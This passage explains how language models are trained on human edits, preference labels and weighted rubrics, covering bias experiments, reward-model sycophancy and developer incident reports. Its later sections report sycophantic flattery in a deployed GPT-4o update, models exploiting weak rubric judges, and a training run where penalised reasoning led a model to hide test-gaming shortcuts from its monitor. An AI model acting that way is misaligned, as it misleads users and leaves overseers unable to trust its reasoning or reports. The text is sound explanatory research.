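If the shop's assistant gets 20 replies in 100 right, $D$ is 0.8. Managers who fully repair half of the faulty replies raise the number of correct replies to 60. Managers who usually fix one fault and leave another might fully repair only one faulty reply in ten, which raises it to 28. A model that imitates the edited replies perfectly will get no more than 60 or 28 replies in 100 right, depending on which managers did the editing, however many edits the shop collects.

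For preference learning, an edit only has to improve the draft. Misra and colleagues assume that people are more likely to change a worse reply into a better one than the reverse, in proportion to how much better it is. They use this to show that pairs of drafts and edits follow the Bradley–Terry model. Their guarantee for preference learning doesn't depend on $\gamma$, so partial repairs are enough. But the number of edits required grows if the drafts and edits don't cover the replies that the trained model might give. If every pair concerns a refund, for example, the pairs provide little information about whether to offer a replacement.

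Learning from how much a draft was edited works best when the drafts already include some good replies and the amount of editing follows a simple pattern. Misra and colleagues analysed this method but didn't run it, because the cautious version in their proof is impractical to compute.

### Thorough and partial edits

To test the other methods, the researchers had one language model write 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails, and another edit them. The editing model had a list of preferences for each kind of document, such as bullet points or a professional greeting. A thorough editor applied the whole list, while a partial editor applied a random selection from it. After training, each model wrote 200 new texts, which a thorough editor corrected. The table shows the number of word changes divided by the number of words in the model's text, averaged over three runs.

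| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference learning | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models during the test | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, partial edits made imitation worse, especially for summaries, but did not harm preference learning. It is less clear which method did better overall. With partial edits of summaries, preference learning led by only 0.10, while the standard deviation between imitation runs was 0.19. The lead disappeared when a different language model did the final editing. For emails, preference learning did better than imitation with both kinds of edits.

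Preference learning on thorough edits of summaries gave worse results than no training. This may be because the DPO formula depends only on how the probabilities of the edit and the draft change relative to each other. If the edit's probability falls from 10% to 5% and the draft's from 10% to 1%, this counts as progress under the formula, although 14 percentage points have gone to other texts that may be worse than both. Misra and colleagues found that models trained with DPO, alone or in combination, tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and had to cut off the repetitions before measuring the results.

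Adding imitation counteracts this by keeping the edited text probable. The combination was by far the best method for summaries, but with partial edits of emails it hardly improved on the untrained model. Misra and colleagues suspect that they gave imitation the wrong weight. The method in the last row tries the trained models in turn and increasingly uses the one whose outputs have needed the least editing, much as the tutoring system in an earlier section chose among rules. This method was seldom the best but always came close.

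Berger and colleagues also found that imitation and preference learning complement each other when the training data are translators' real edits. Before this training, their model scored 65.1 for translation into Russian on an automatic quality scale up to 100, partly because it often translated its instructions instead of the text. Preference learning alone raised the score to 72.9 and imitation alone to 93.6. Imitation followed by the combined method reached 94.8, slightly above the translators' edited versions, which scored 93.8. Preference learning can change which of a model's likely answers ranks first, but it is a poor way to teach a task that the model can't yet do.

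Training can also penalize only the words that the editor removed. DPO lowers the probability of the whole draft, even if the editor kept nearly all of it. Yao and colleagues instead aligned each draft with its edited version, lowered the probability of the deleted words and raised that of the words kept or added. A small model trained this way wrote notes slightly more similar to the edited ones than those produced after training with imitation or DPO.

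### Turning edits back into a written rule

Training a model on edits changes the model but doesn't produce a description of what it has learned. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that leaves the model unchanged and uses the edits to write down what the user seems to want. After a substantial edit, a language model describes a preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points", and the system stores the description with a numerical summary of the document. For a new document, the system finds the most similar earlier ones, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the model's instructions.

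The test used a simulated user who wanted different styles for different kinds of documents. Over 200 rounds, the best versions of the system reduced editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with no learning. Giving the model the user's true preferences would have reduced it by 86% and 94%.

The results depended heavily on applying a description to the right documents. Two simpler systems inferred a single preference for everything the user edited, and they increased the editing of summaries by 20% and 35%. A user who wants bullet points in encyclopedia articles may not want them in a children's story. A system that turns an edit into a rule therefore has to guess the rule's scope, whereas a person writing the rule could state it.

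The user can read the guess and correct it, which is an advantage over a reward model. For example, the shop's owner can change the description "avoid refunds" to "ask for a photograph before promising a refund". *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) describes a way to improve such guesses automatically. The system writes a text using its current description, compares that text with one by the user, and revises the description to account for the differences.

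Gao and colleagues also had three people edit a small sample of summaries. These editors made about twice as many changes to the system's summaries as to those written with the true preferences. But the researchers had told them which preferences to apply, so these edits didn't reflect the editors' own views either.

The main weakness of the simulated tests is that the editors, like the simulated judges in the robot experiments, have no private information or prejudices. Even if the editors were biased, the measure of success would hide it, because it counts fewer edits as improvement. If a shop's managers delete refunds for coats because they distrust complaints about clothing, a model that learns to refuse those refunds will need fewer edits and appear to have improved.

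### What professional writers change

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, paid 18 writers with formal training in creative writing to improve 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction written by three language models. The writers made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph. Of these, 28% addressed awkward wording, 20% poor sentence structure, 18% unnecessary explanation and 17% clichés. About three-quarters of the edits replaced text, and 8% inserted new text.

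Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One made 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others 6.0 and 6.3. Their agreement on which passages to change was 0.57, where 1 is complete overlap, but only 0.23 when they also had to name the same kind of fault. Two writers changed a phrase about "an unsettling sense of mystery", one calling it a cliché and the other purple prose, while the third left it alone. Models each trained on a different writer's edits would therefore learn partly different things, and the stated reasons for the edits would differ even more than the edits.

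The writers agreed more about the results. Twelve of them ranked versions of paragraphs they had not worked on, without knowing where each version came from. They ranked the writer's edit first 65% of the time and the unedited paragraph last 60% of the time. Versions that a language model edited using examples of the writers' changes ranked in between. Giving the model the exact passages a writer had changed did not improve or lower the average rank of its versions, so the writers did better mainly because they knew what to write instead.

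In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a reward model on 1,000 of these edited paragraphs to choose between draft and edit and to predict the writers' quality scores. When nine experienced writers compared new texts, they preferred the one the model scored higher 66% of the time. Agreement rose to 72% when the model's scores differed by more than one point out of ten.

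But on 1,959 comparisons judged by ordinary users of a chatbot website, the same model was right only 51% of the time, close to chance. The researchers suggest that these judgments are broader and noisier. The public may also not share the taste of people who studied creative writing. The editors and the expert judges had similar training, so any taste they shared would look like quality in the expert test. A developer who trained a model on the editors' changes would spread that taste to every user.

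Paid editors can also share habits that have little to do with quality. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had annotators revise chatbot replies according to other people's written feedback, but some followed their own opinions instead. Those annotators shortened the replies by an average of 122 characters, while edits that followed the feedback lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues point out that deleting text is easier than writing it. Training on the edits that didn't follow the feedback would teach a model that shorter replies are better.

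### Edits stay close to the draft

Edits rarely show what a person would have written without a draft. In Yao and colleagues' study, doctors and scribes changed about 6% of the words in the software's notes, whereas notes that people had written independently differed from the software's in about 46%. Much of that gap is harmless, since an editor has no reason to replace good wording.

Wang and colleagues trained a model to revise replies by imitating their annotators' edits, but it often just copied the draft. They suspect that because the edits kept most of the original, copying was an easy way to get most words right. For further training, they then collected examples in which a real edit was better than an unchanged copy.

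Chakrabarty and colleagues found that edited AI paragraphs didn't fully prepare their reward model to recognise better human writing, so they added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors and 80 published ones by creative-writing students before using it to compare writing by people and language models.

The problem grows when a company replaces its model but keeps the old edits. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, studied this at Amazon, where translators had corrected an older system's translations from English into Hindi. Of about 24,000 corrected texts, 55% were closer to the old system's draft than to a newer model's translation, and 24% were closer to the newer model's translation. The corrected texts were mostly worse than what the newer model could write, but they reflected the translators' knowledge of the company's preferred style.

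The researchers tried to teach the newer model that knowledge and measured the share of its translations that passed all seven quality checks. Imitating the edits raised the share by only 1.8 percentage points, and DPO lowered it by 0.4. Their own method makes both the old draft and its edited version less probable, but reduces the draft's probability more. It also keeps the newer model's original translation from becoming less probable and limits how much the model's next-word probabilities can change. This method raised the share by 14.9 points when a language model judged the translations, and by 13.8 when professional translators judged a smaller sample. The translations improved in style and fluency but became somewhat less accurate.

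Imitation produced the translations most similar to the translators' edits, but it improved quality only slightly. Similarity to edited drafts is therefore a doubtful measure of success, and Yao and colleagues relied on it for much of their evidence.

Faults that nobody edits are harder to study. In the data that Berger and colleagues used, translators left 56.7% of the Russian drafts unchanged but only 6.4% of the German ones. These figures don't show how many faults the translators missed, because the two sets came from different systems and subjects, and many of the Russian drafts may have been fine. Editors, like planners who choose which forecasts to override, don't record why they left something alone. Imitation uses an unchanged draft as an approved example, and a penalty based on editing gives it a perfect score. Preference learning can't use it, because the draft and the final version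 are identical. If a busy manager at the shop sends a wrong refund promise without reading it, the first two methods will teach the assistant to make the promise again.

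## Experiments that trace bias into trained language models

A researcher has to know how biased the judges' decisions were to tell whether a model has picked up their bias. Researchers can add a bias of known size to a set of judgments and measure how much of it appears in the trained model. Gaebler and colleagues did this with preference labels in September 2026. They used the same kind of biased labels to train ordinary reward models and to set the weights on written criteria, and compared how much bias carried over with each method.

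### From a constitution to 89 weights

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 break Claude's constitution into 329 items, each with a definition of one behaviour, a scale, the passage it came from and notes for the grader. One item measures whether a clever argument moves the model towards something it should never do. A reply scores 0 if the model doesn't waver, 1 if it concedes that the rule might have exceptions, and 2 if it breaks the rule or comes close.

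Over several rounds of revision, they split items that mixed opposite behaviours. For example, they divided an item on political balance into one for how fully a reply argues the left-wing case and another for how fully it argues the right-wing case. A single balance score could not have distinguished a reply that argued both sides from one that argued neither.

Some behaviours cannot be recognised from a reply alone. Praise for a poem is sycophantic only if the model would have praised it less without knowing that the user liked it. The first version of the sycophancy item looked for signs such as praising language, so it risked penalising deserved praise. With the revised item, the grader removes the user's opinion from the message, gets a fresh reply from the same model, and scores how much closer the original reply is to what the user wanted. The discrimination item uses the same procedure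 but removes names and other signs of who the person is.

Many items rarely came up in the study's four tasks, so the researchers kept only the 89 that varied enough to be useful or that they planned to adjust. Three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) each scored candidate replies on these items. Each model also ranked the replies, with the full constitution in its instructions. The researchers then used an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to full rankings to find the weights on the 89 scores that made these rankings most probable. The weighted sum of the scores was the reward. For each training message, they picked the candidate with the highest reward and trained the same open model to write replies like it.

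No human annotator ranked the replies, so the planted bias stands in for a human one.

### A planted preference for stereotypes

In the job task, the model read a description of a person and recommended one of two openings. Women made up at least 90% of workers in one occupation and at most 10% in the other. Each description appeared once with a woman's name and once with a man's, and only the name and pronouns changed.

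Whenever a label went against the stereotype, the researchers flipped it with probability $q$. Before the flips, 52% to 58% of labels matched the stereotype, depending on the model. If the share starts at 55%, a $q$ of 0.4 raises it to about 73%, and a $q$ of 1 raises it to 100%. The researchers trained five ordinary reward models on these labels and also refitted the rubric's weights to them. They then used each reward model to choose replies to 2,000 new job messages and trained a language model on its choices.

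With ordinary reward models, the trained language model recommended jobs by sex more often as the share of flipped labels rose, but the share of stereotyped recommendations hardly changed with rubric rewards. Results were similar for all three language models.

The bias also spread to films, although the biased labels had concerned only jobs. The researchers named a friend and asked the trained models which of two films to suggest, one that women had rated more favourably than men and one that men had rated more favourably than women. The models trained through ordinary reward models matched films to the friend's sex more often. Matching a film to someone's sex does less harm than matching a job to it.

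The rubric resisted because of what its discrimination item measures. Suppose a model that doesn't know the applicant's name would recommend electrician over dental hygienist. On the discrimination item, recommending electrician then scores 0 and recommending dental hygienist scores 3, whether the applicant is a woman or a man. Fully biased labels prefer dental hygienist for Sarah and electrician for Michael. If the item has weight $w$, the probability of predicting both labels correctly is

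$$\sigma(3w)\,\sigma(-3w),$$

which is highest when $w$ is 0. The item records that someone's name changed the recommendation but not which sex benefited, so no weight on it can express a preference for stereotypes. An ordinary reward model reads both the name and the job, and can learn to pair them. Gaebler and colleagues caution that the rubric could still pass on the bias through other items if their scores happened to go with stereotyped recommendations.

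The comparison is not quite even. The researchers trained the ordinary reward models on 400 job pairs, all subject to the flips. They fitted the rubric's weights to 200 of those pairs plus 600 unaltered rankings from the other tasks, which may have diluted the bias. They also trained only one language model for each setting.

### The same method on human scores

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) uses real human judgments and avoids the problem of unequal data. The study used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as correct, then raised men's scores by an average of $b$ points and lowered women's by the same average, with $b$ between 0 and 2.5. At the largest value, men scored on average 5 points higher than women who had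 the same original score.

They trained one set of models on text embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent a document but have no individual meaning. Another set used 396 measures developed with the admissions staff, such as grades in particular subjects and the strength of recommendations. To test for bias, the researchers made a male and a female version of each application and compared the predicted scores. They proved that the average difference is

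$$\text{bias}=\text{bias}_0+2b\,\Delta,$$

where $\text{bias}_0$ is the difference for a model trained on the unaltered scores. $\Delta$ measures how much switching from the female to the male version raises the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. For the embeddings, $\Delta$ was 0.91 and $\text{bias}_0$ was −0.64. When $b$ is 2.5, the formula gives a gap of 3.9 points, so most of the planted advantage gets through. At that level, an embedding model that picked the top fifth of applicants would have admitted almost no women.

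Removing names and pronouns didn't hide the applicants' sex. Given one man's application and one woman's, a model correctly identified which was which 99.6% of the time from the full embeddings and 81.3% of the time from embeddings of the redacted text. With the 396 measures, it was correct only 61.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. Models that used these measures gave the male and female versions almost the same score, no matter how large the planted bias was. They predicted the biased scores less accurately than the embedding models did, but predicted the original scores more accurately.

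The models did learn a different planted bias. The researchers raised the scores of applicants who had majored in business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men, and lowered everyone else's. The models learned to overvalue these majors because the rubric included them. Changing an applicant's apparent sex still made almost no difference, but the average quality of the admitted applicants fell as the bias grew, and eventually dropped below that of the applicants the embedding models chose. A rubric that can block a prejudice about something it leaves out offers much less protection when the prejudice is about something it includes.

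Leaving out information also discards useful knowledge. When the researchers used only a random tenth of the features, the models still treated men and women almost equally but chose weaker applicants. Isley and colleagues also note that sex or ethnicity can be relevant in some medical predictions. In the online shop, criteria that ignore the product would keep the assistant from learning the managers' distrust of clothing complaints, but also from learning from their labels that kettles from the March batch are faulty.

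### Agreement that labels reward

Sycophancy is a bias that arises in preference labels without researchers planting it. According to Shapira and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

According to the mathematics described earlier, training can greatly amplify such a bias. Shapira and colleagues tested this on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's reply. They split the questions by whether a reward model gave higher average scores to agreement or to correction. A language model then wrote several replies to each question, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. With more replies to choose from, the chosen reply was more likely to endorse the user's mistake where the reward favoured agreement,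 and more likely to correct it where the reward favoured correction. A language model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before.

With light optimisation, the change in the rate of agreement is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of replies that agreed with the user before training. A biased reward therefore does little harm at first to a model that already corrects the user reliably.

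Newer reward models still have this bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *One Bias After Another*, using questions with known answers. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the right answer highest. They then added a suggestion from the user and checked how often the model favoured answers that agreed with it.

| Reward model | Favoured agreement with a wrong suggestion | Favoured agreement with a correct suggestion |
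|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

When the user made a wrong suggestion, the AllenAI model reversed most of its correct verdicts. Even the best model on this measure reversed almost a quarter.

Fein and colleagues also found that when a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. The older model favoured long answers to school mathematics problems. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Because the researchers tested finished reward models, their results don't show how much of each bias came from human annotators.

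### A judge that broke the written principle

Written principles can fail in a similar way. Gemma's instructions contained the whole constitution, including the parts that discourage sycophancy. Yet when Gaebler and colleagues fitted the rubric's weights to Gemma's rankings, the weight on sycophancy was positive, so the reward favoured replies that shifted towards the user's opinion. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. A single weight among 89 is not conclusive, since it may partly reflect another quality Gemma liked that tended to accompany sycophancy. Still, putting a principle in the judge's instructions doesn't guarantee that the resulting reward will follow it.

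The researchers corrected this by subtracting a penalty for sycophancy. They also penalised shifting away from the user's opinion, since a model could otherwise learn to contradict people for the sake of it. They then asked the trained models to rate pieces of writing from 1 to 5 after the user said they liked or disliked each piece. Larger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings for all three models. The training texts were poems and mathematical solutions, but the difference also shrank for written arguments. Some of the difference remained, partly because the grader made mistakes, so the reply it scored lowest for sycophancy was not always the least sycophantic.

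A more general safeguard is to restrict the signs of the weights, so that a desirable behaviour can't have a negative weight and an undesirable one can't have a positive weight. The rankings still determine how much each behaviour counts. Gemma's rankings could then give sycophancy a weight of at most zero, and a weight of zero removes the incentive without adding a penalty. The researchers left the two political items unrestricted. The main results were similar with and without the limits.

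Dawes would probably have approved of this arrangement, since he found that people are better at judging whether a fact should count for or against something than how much it should count. But restricting a weight's sign doesn't prevent the weight from being far too large or too small, and someone still has to decide which behaviours are desirable.

### Two weights that changed a model's politics

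The political experiment shows how much influence that person has. The researchers changed the reward $r$ to

$$r'=r+\frac{\beta_{\text{lean}}}{2}\,s\,(\phi_{\text{right}}-\phi_{\text{left}}),$$

where $\phi_{\text{right}}$ and $\phi_{\text{left}}$ measure how fully a reply argues each side and $s$ is the standard deviation of the original reward. When $\beta_{\text{lean}}$ is 1, a reply gains one standard deviation if it argues the conservative case one level more fully and the liberal case one level less fully.

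The training questions covered 18 subjects, including immigration, taxation and healthcare. Seven others, such as abortion, guns and climate, appeared only in the final test. Raising $\beta_{\text{lean}}$ made all three models' answers more conservative on both sets of subjects. The researchers could move the models across roughly the range of political positions that existing language models cover, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of that range.

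Changing two weights therefore affected answers on subjects that the training questions did not cover. A developer could cause this deliberately or by sincerely misjudging what balance requires.

Changing a weight can also have side effects. When the researchers increased the reward for four kinds of helpfulness, answers became more helpful but also more harmful, even though no weight on a harm item had changed. The increase in harmfulness extended to categories of harmful request that training had left out. Greater helpfulness also made some models more liberal. Adjusting the political weights had little effect on harmfulness.

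The study has several other limits. The models learned only from the best of a fixed set of prepared replies, so they couldn't try out new ways to earn a high score, as they could have in reinforcement learning. The researchers adjusted only a few of the behaviours in the rubric. The same model scored the items, ranked the replies and underwent training, so any misunderstanding it had could affect every stage. For GPT-OSS, the rubric's rankings of replies to harmful requests correlated with those of established reward models at only 0.35 to 0.45. The low correlation is not necessarily a fault, since those reward models have their own biases.

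### Who writes the principles, and whether they are consistent

If a few weights or sentences can have so much influence, it matters who chooses them. In 2024, Huang and colleagues proposed Collective Constitutional AI, in which participants suggest principles and then vote on a selection of them. Bell and colleagues describe the method as collecting general principles directly from people instead of inferring them from labels. Voting can't remove a prejudice that most voters share, though it can reject one person's odd suggestion.

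How people's views are counted also matters. Bell and colleagues grouped people's written values to keep distinct views represented, including less common ones. A language model then summarised the five most central statements in each group as a principle. This makes it feasible to consult very large numbers of people, but the model chooses the final wording, which may differ from what anyone meant.

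Principles written by many people, or by one company over several years, can also conflict. Suppose the shop's rules are to treat customers generously and to promise only what the returns policy allows. If a loyal customer tries to return a coat one day late, the rules conflict, and the model or annotator judging the reply has to choose between them. *Mind the Gap* (2026), citing work by Buyl and colleagues, explains that such conflicts and gaps give annotators and training algorithms considerable discretion over which outputs rank highest. A judge's bias can therefore influence training even when everyone is trying to follow the rules.

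These conflicts also occur in the rules that developers publish. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which values conflict and gave them to twelve leading models. It found principles that contradicted each other, were open to several interpretations, or were too coarse to distinguish a good reply from a poor one. The models broke the published rules 5 to 13 times as often in the scenarios where they disagreed most. *Mind the Gap* adds that even models trained on the same rules disagreed. A developer can look for unclear rules by giving the same scenario to several models and checking where their answers differ.

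### Answers that satisfy a rubric without being good

Even consistent criteria have gaps, and a model can find them by trial and error during reinforcement learning. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of weighted criteria. A single AI judge decided which criteria each answer met. The researchers compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, which is much more expensive to run.

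The researchers used three leading models from different developers as a reference. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of criteria the training judge had just begun to credit that all three reference models rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with most reference models before training | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
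| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, wrongly credited only about one criterion in ten on medical answers before training. But the model in training learned to write what the judge wrongly accepted. Its score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the judge's scores for it kept rising. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the rubric in much the same way when trained on medicine with the same judge.

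The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but the kinds of error were nearly the same. The most common was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. For example, if the shop's criterion is "explains the returns policy and asks for the order number", a judge might accept a reply that only explains the policy. Judges also gave credit for claims that the answer never made, or accepted an answer because it was on the right topic.

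Problems remained even with a better judge. The reference models preferred the trained model's answers when they used the criteria, but similar judges without the criteria preferred the answers from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest, based on correlational evidence, that the criteria encouraged long answers with many claims because they mostly rewarded the presence of particular content.

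People writing criteria can easily list what a good answer should contain and forget to say what it should leave out. The omission then affects every answer scored with those criteria.

### Reach, visibility and repair

Biases in labels and in weights both affected cases outside the training data, but a weight's effects are easier to predict. A weight can influence any choice between replies that score differently on its item, so a developer can work out much of its effect from the item's definition. The developer of an ordinary reward model, by contrast, would have had little reason to expect labels about electricians to affect advice about films. Weights can still have side effects that are harder to predict, such as the increase in harmful answers.

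A bias in a weight is also easier to see, provided that the rubric has an item for it. Gemma's reward for sycophancy was visible in the sign of one weight. To find the same bias in an ordinary reward model, Fein and colleagues had to compare its verdicts with and without the user's suggestion. But a rubric that omits a fault can make a worse model look better, as it did for Mahmoud and colleagues. Developers need to test for such omissions with judges who don't use the rubric, just as developers who rely on labels have to test for what annotators overlooked.

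Some biases in reward models can be reduced without new labels. Fein and colleagues found patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer. Removing these patterns reduced the biases, and average accuracy on a general test went from 70.1% to between 69.3% and 70.1%. Sycophancy was harder to remove because the models represented agreement with a mistaken user in much the same way as agreement with a correct one. Reducing agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other problems.

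The rubric's sycophancy item may have worked better because it compares each reply with one written without knowledge of the user's opinion, so the model isn't penalized for agreeing with a user who is right if it would have said the same thing without knowing their view. However, the two studies used different tasks. Each check also requires another reply and another grading step.

Rubrics are easier to edit, but a developer first has to find the fault. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in AI judges to study when models start exploiting them and whether an AI agent can detect the exploitation from training records. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor*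 (2026) is meant to repair faulty criteria before training begins. A developer who makes any of these repairs, or corrects labels, still has to retrain a language model that has already learned the bias.

These studies don't establish whether a biased principle or a set of biased labels does more damage. Gaebler and colleagues planted a gender bias in labels but a political preference in weights, and the two biases also differed in strength. A direct test would give the same prejudice to people who write criteria and to people who label replies, then count how many of the trained models' answers change in each case.

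## What developers have reported from deployed models

Developers of commercial chatbots rarely publish tests like that, but they have sometimes explained how training on human judgment went wrong. OpenAI's account of a failed ChatGPT update is about corrections, and Google's account of a misapplied penalty is about a constraint.

### Thumbs-up as a reward

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. At the time, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

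OpenAI first trains its models to imitate good replies written by people or by earlier models. It then uses reinforcement learning with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's public rulebook), and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on replies. Each click is a correction, because it judges a single output. It gives even less information than a preference label, because the user neither compares two replies nor gives a reason.

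The clicks are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how sudden the effect of such a change can be. Suppose the primary signal scores a reply that corrects the user 1 point above a reply that flatters them, while user feedback scores the flattering reply 3 points higher. If user feedback has weight $w$ and the primary signal has the rest, the correcting reply leads by

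$$(1-w)-3w=1-4w .$$

The lead is 0.6 when user feedback has a weight of 10%, 0.2 at 20% and −0.2 at 30%. With equal starting odds and the penalty of 0.1 used in earlier examples, the trained model would correct the user 99.8%, 88% and 12% of the time. A developer who raised the weight from 10% to 20% would see a modest decline in corrections, but at 30% the model would usually fail to correct the user.

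OpenAI's GPT‑4o update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed only too much attention to short-term feedback. The ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI did not report retraining the model without them, so how much they contributed is unknown.

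The case fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people's labels favour sycophancy more when they judge replies to their own prompts. Someone who has just described a plan to quit their job is poorly placed to judge whether the plan deserves praise.

### Why the tests missed it

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the new model on prepared test questions, and it generally did well. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies, and usage with those for the existing model. These users seemed to like the new model. But this test relied partly on the same kind of judgment as the new reward, so it could easily share the same bias. The simulated editing experiments had a similar weakness, because they counted fewer edits as an improvement even if the editors were wrong.

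The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, and OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, but none of the tests required for launch measured it. The only warning came from expert testers, who know the Model Spec well and chat with each new model before its release. Some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this vague impression against favourable numbers and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

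A few people who knew the written standard thus noticed a problem that didn't show in the users' combined ratings. They didn't identify it as sycophancy, though, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The written rule also didn't prevent the problem by itself, because whatever part of the reward reflected the Model Spec was too weak to keep the model from flattering people. No launch test checked for sycophancy.

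OpenAI's first fix was another general instruction. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and it says this reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. An instruction can take effect at once in every conversation, whereas OpenAI would have had to collect new thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then train the model again.

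Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even when user tests looked good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and improve its tests of whether models follow the Model Spec. It said it would give users' long-term satisfaction much more weight in training. OpenAI did not say in either account that it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

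### A penalty on the model's reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can use another model to check this text for signs of misbehaviour. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that reasoning models often openly state a plan to cheat, with phrases such as "Let's hack". It warned that heavily penalising such statements to stop the cheating could teach models to hide their intentions and continue to misbehave.

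Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that applied this pressure by accident. The run included a penalty for shortcuts, or ways to score well without doing the task, such as writing code that recognises the tests instead of solving the problem. But the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

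If the number of shortcuts grew in proportion to those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, and the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who counted suspicious words would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen by about a quarter.

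Google compared this run with a similar one in which the reasoning was no longer visible. Words related to hacking stayed about equally frequent throughout the second run, which suggests that the penalty caused their decline in the first. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, which may have happened anyway as the model found more of them.

A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it. Giving it up loses the reward that the shortcut earns, while not mentioning it may lose nothing, so training tends to favour not mentioning it. The same problem arose in the mathematical example, where the detector never registered one of the two fast actions. A limit on a visible sign of some behaviour can change the sign without changing the behaviour. In the online shop, for example, an assistant that loses reward for the word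 "refund" may start promising customers their money back.

The shop's owner could instead penalise the promise itself, however the assistant words it. This is better but requires a detector for promises, and the assistant may still find wording that gets past it. Penalising the reasoning also spoils a source of information that developers could have used to find other problems. Dragan and Popa give the training run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

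Google's figures come from a small training run that was not part of any production model, so they don't show that the public used a model with this fault. OpenAI has reported the same kind of accident in models it released, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss in how useful the written reasoning was for monitoring, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure would make the reasoning less reliable.

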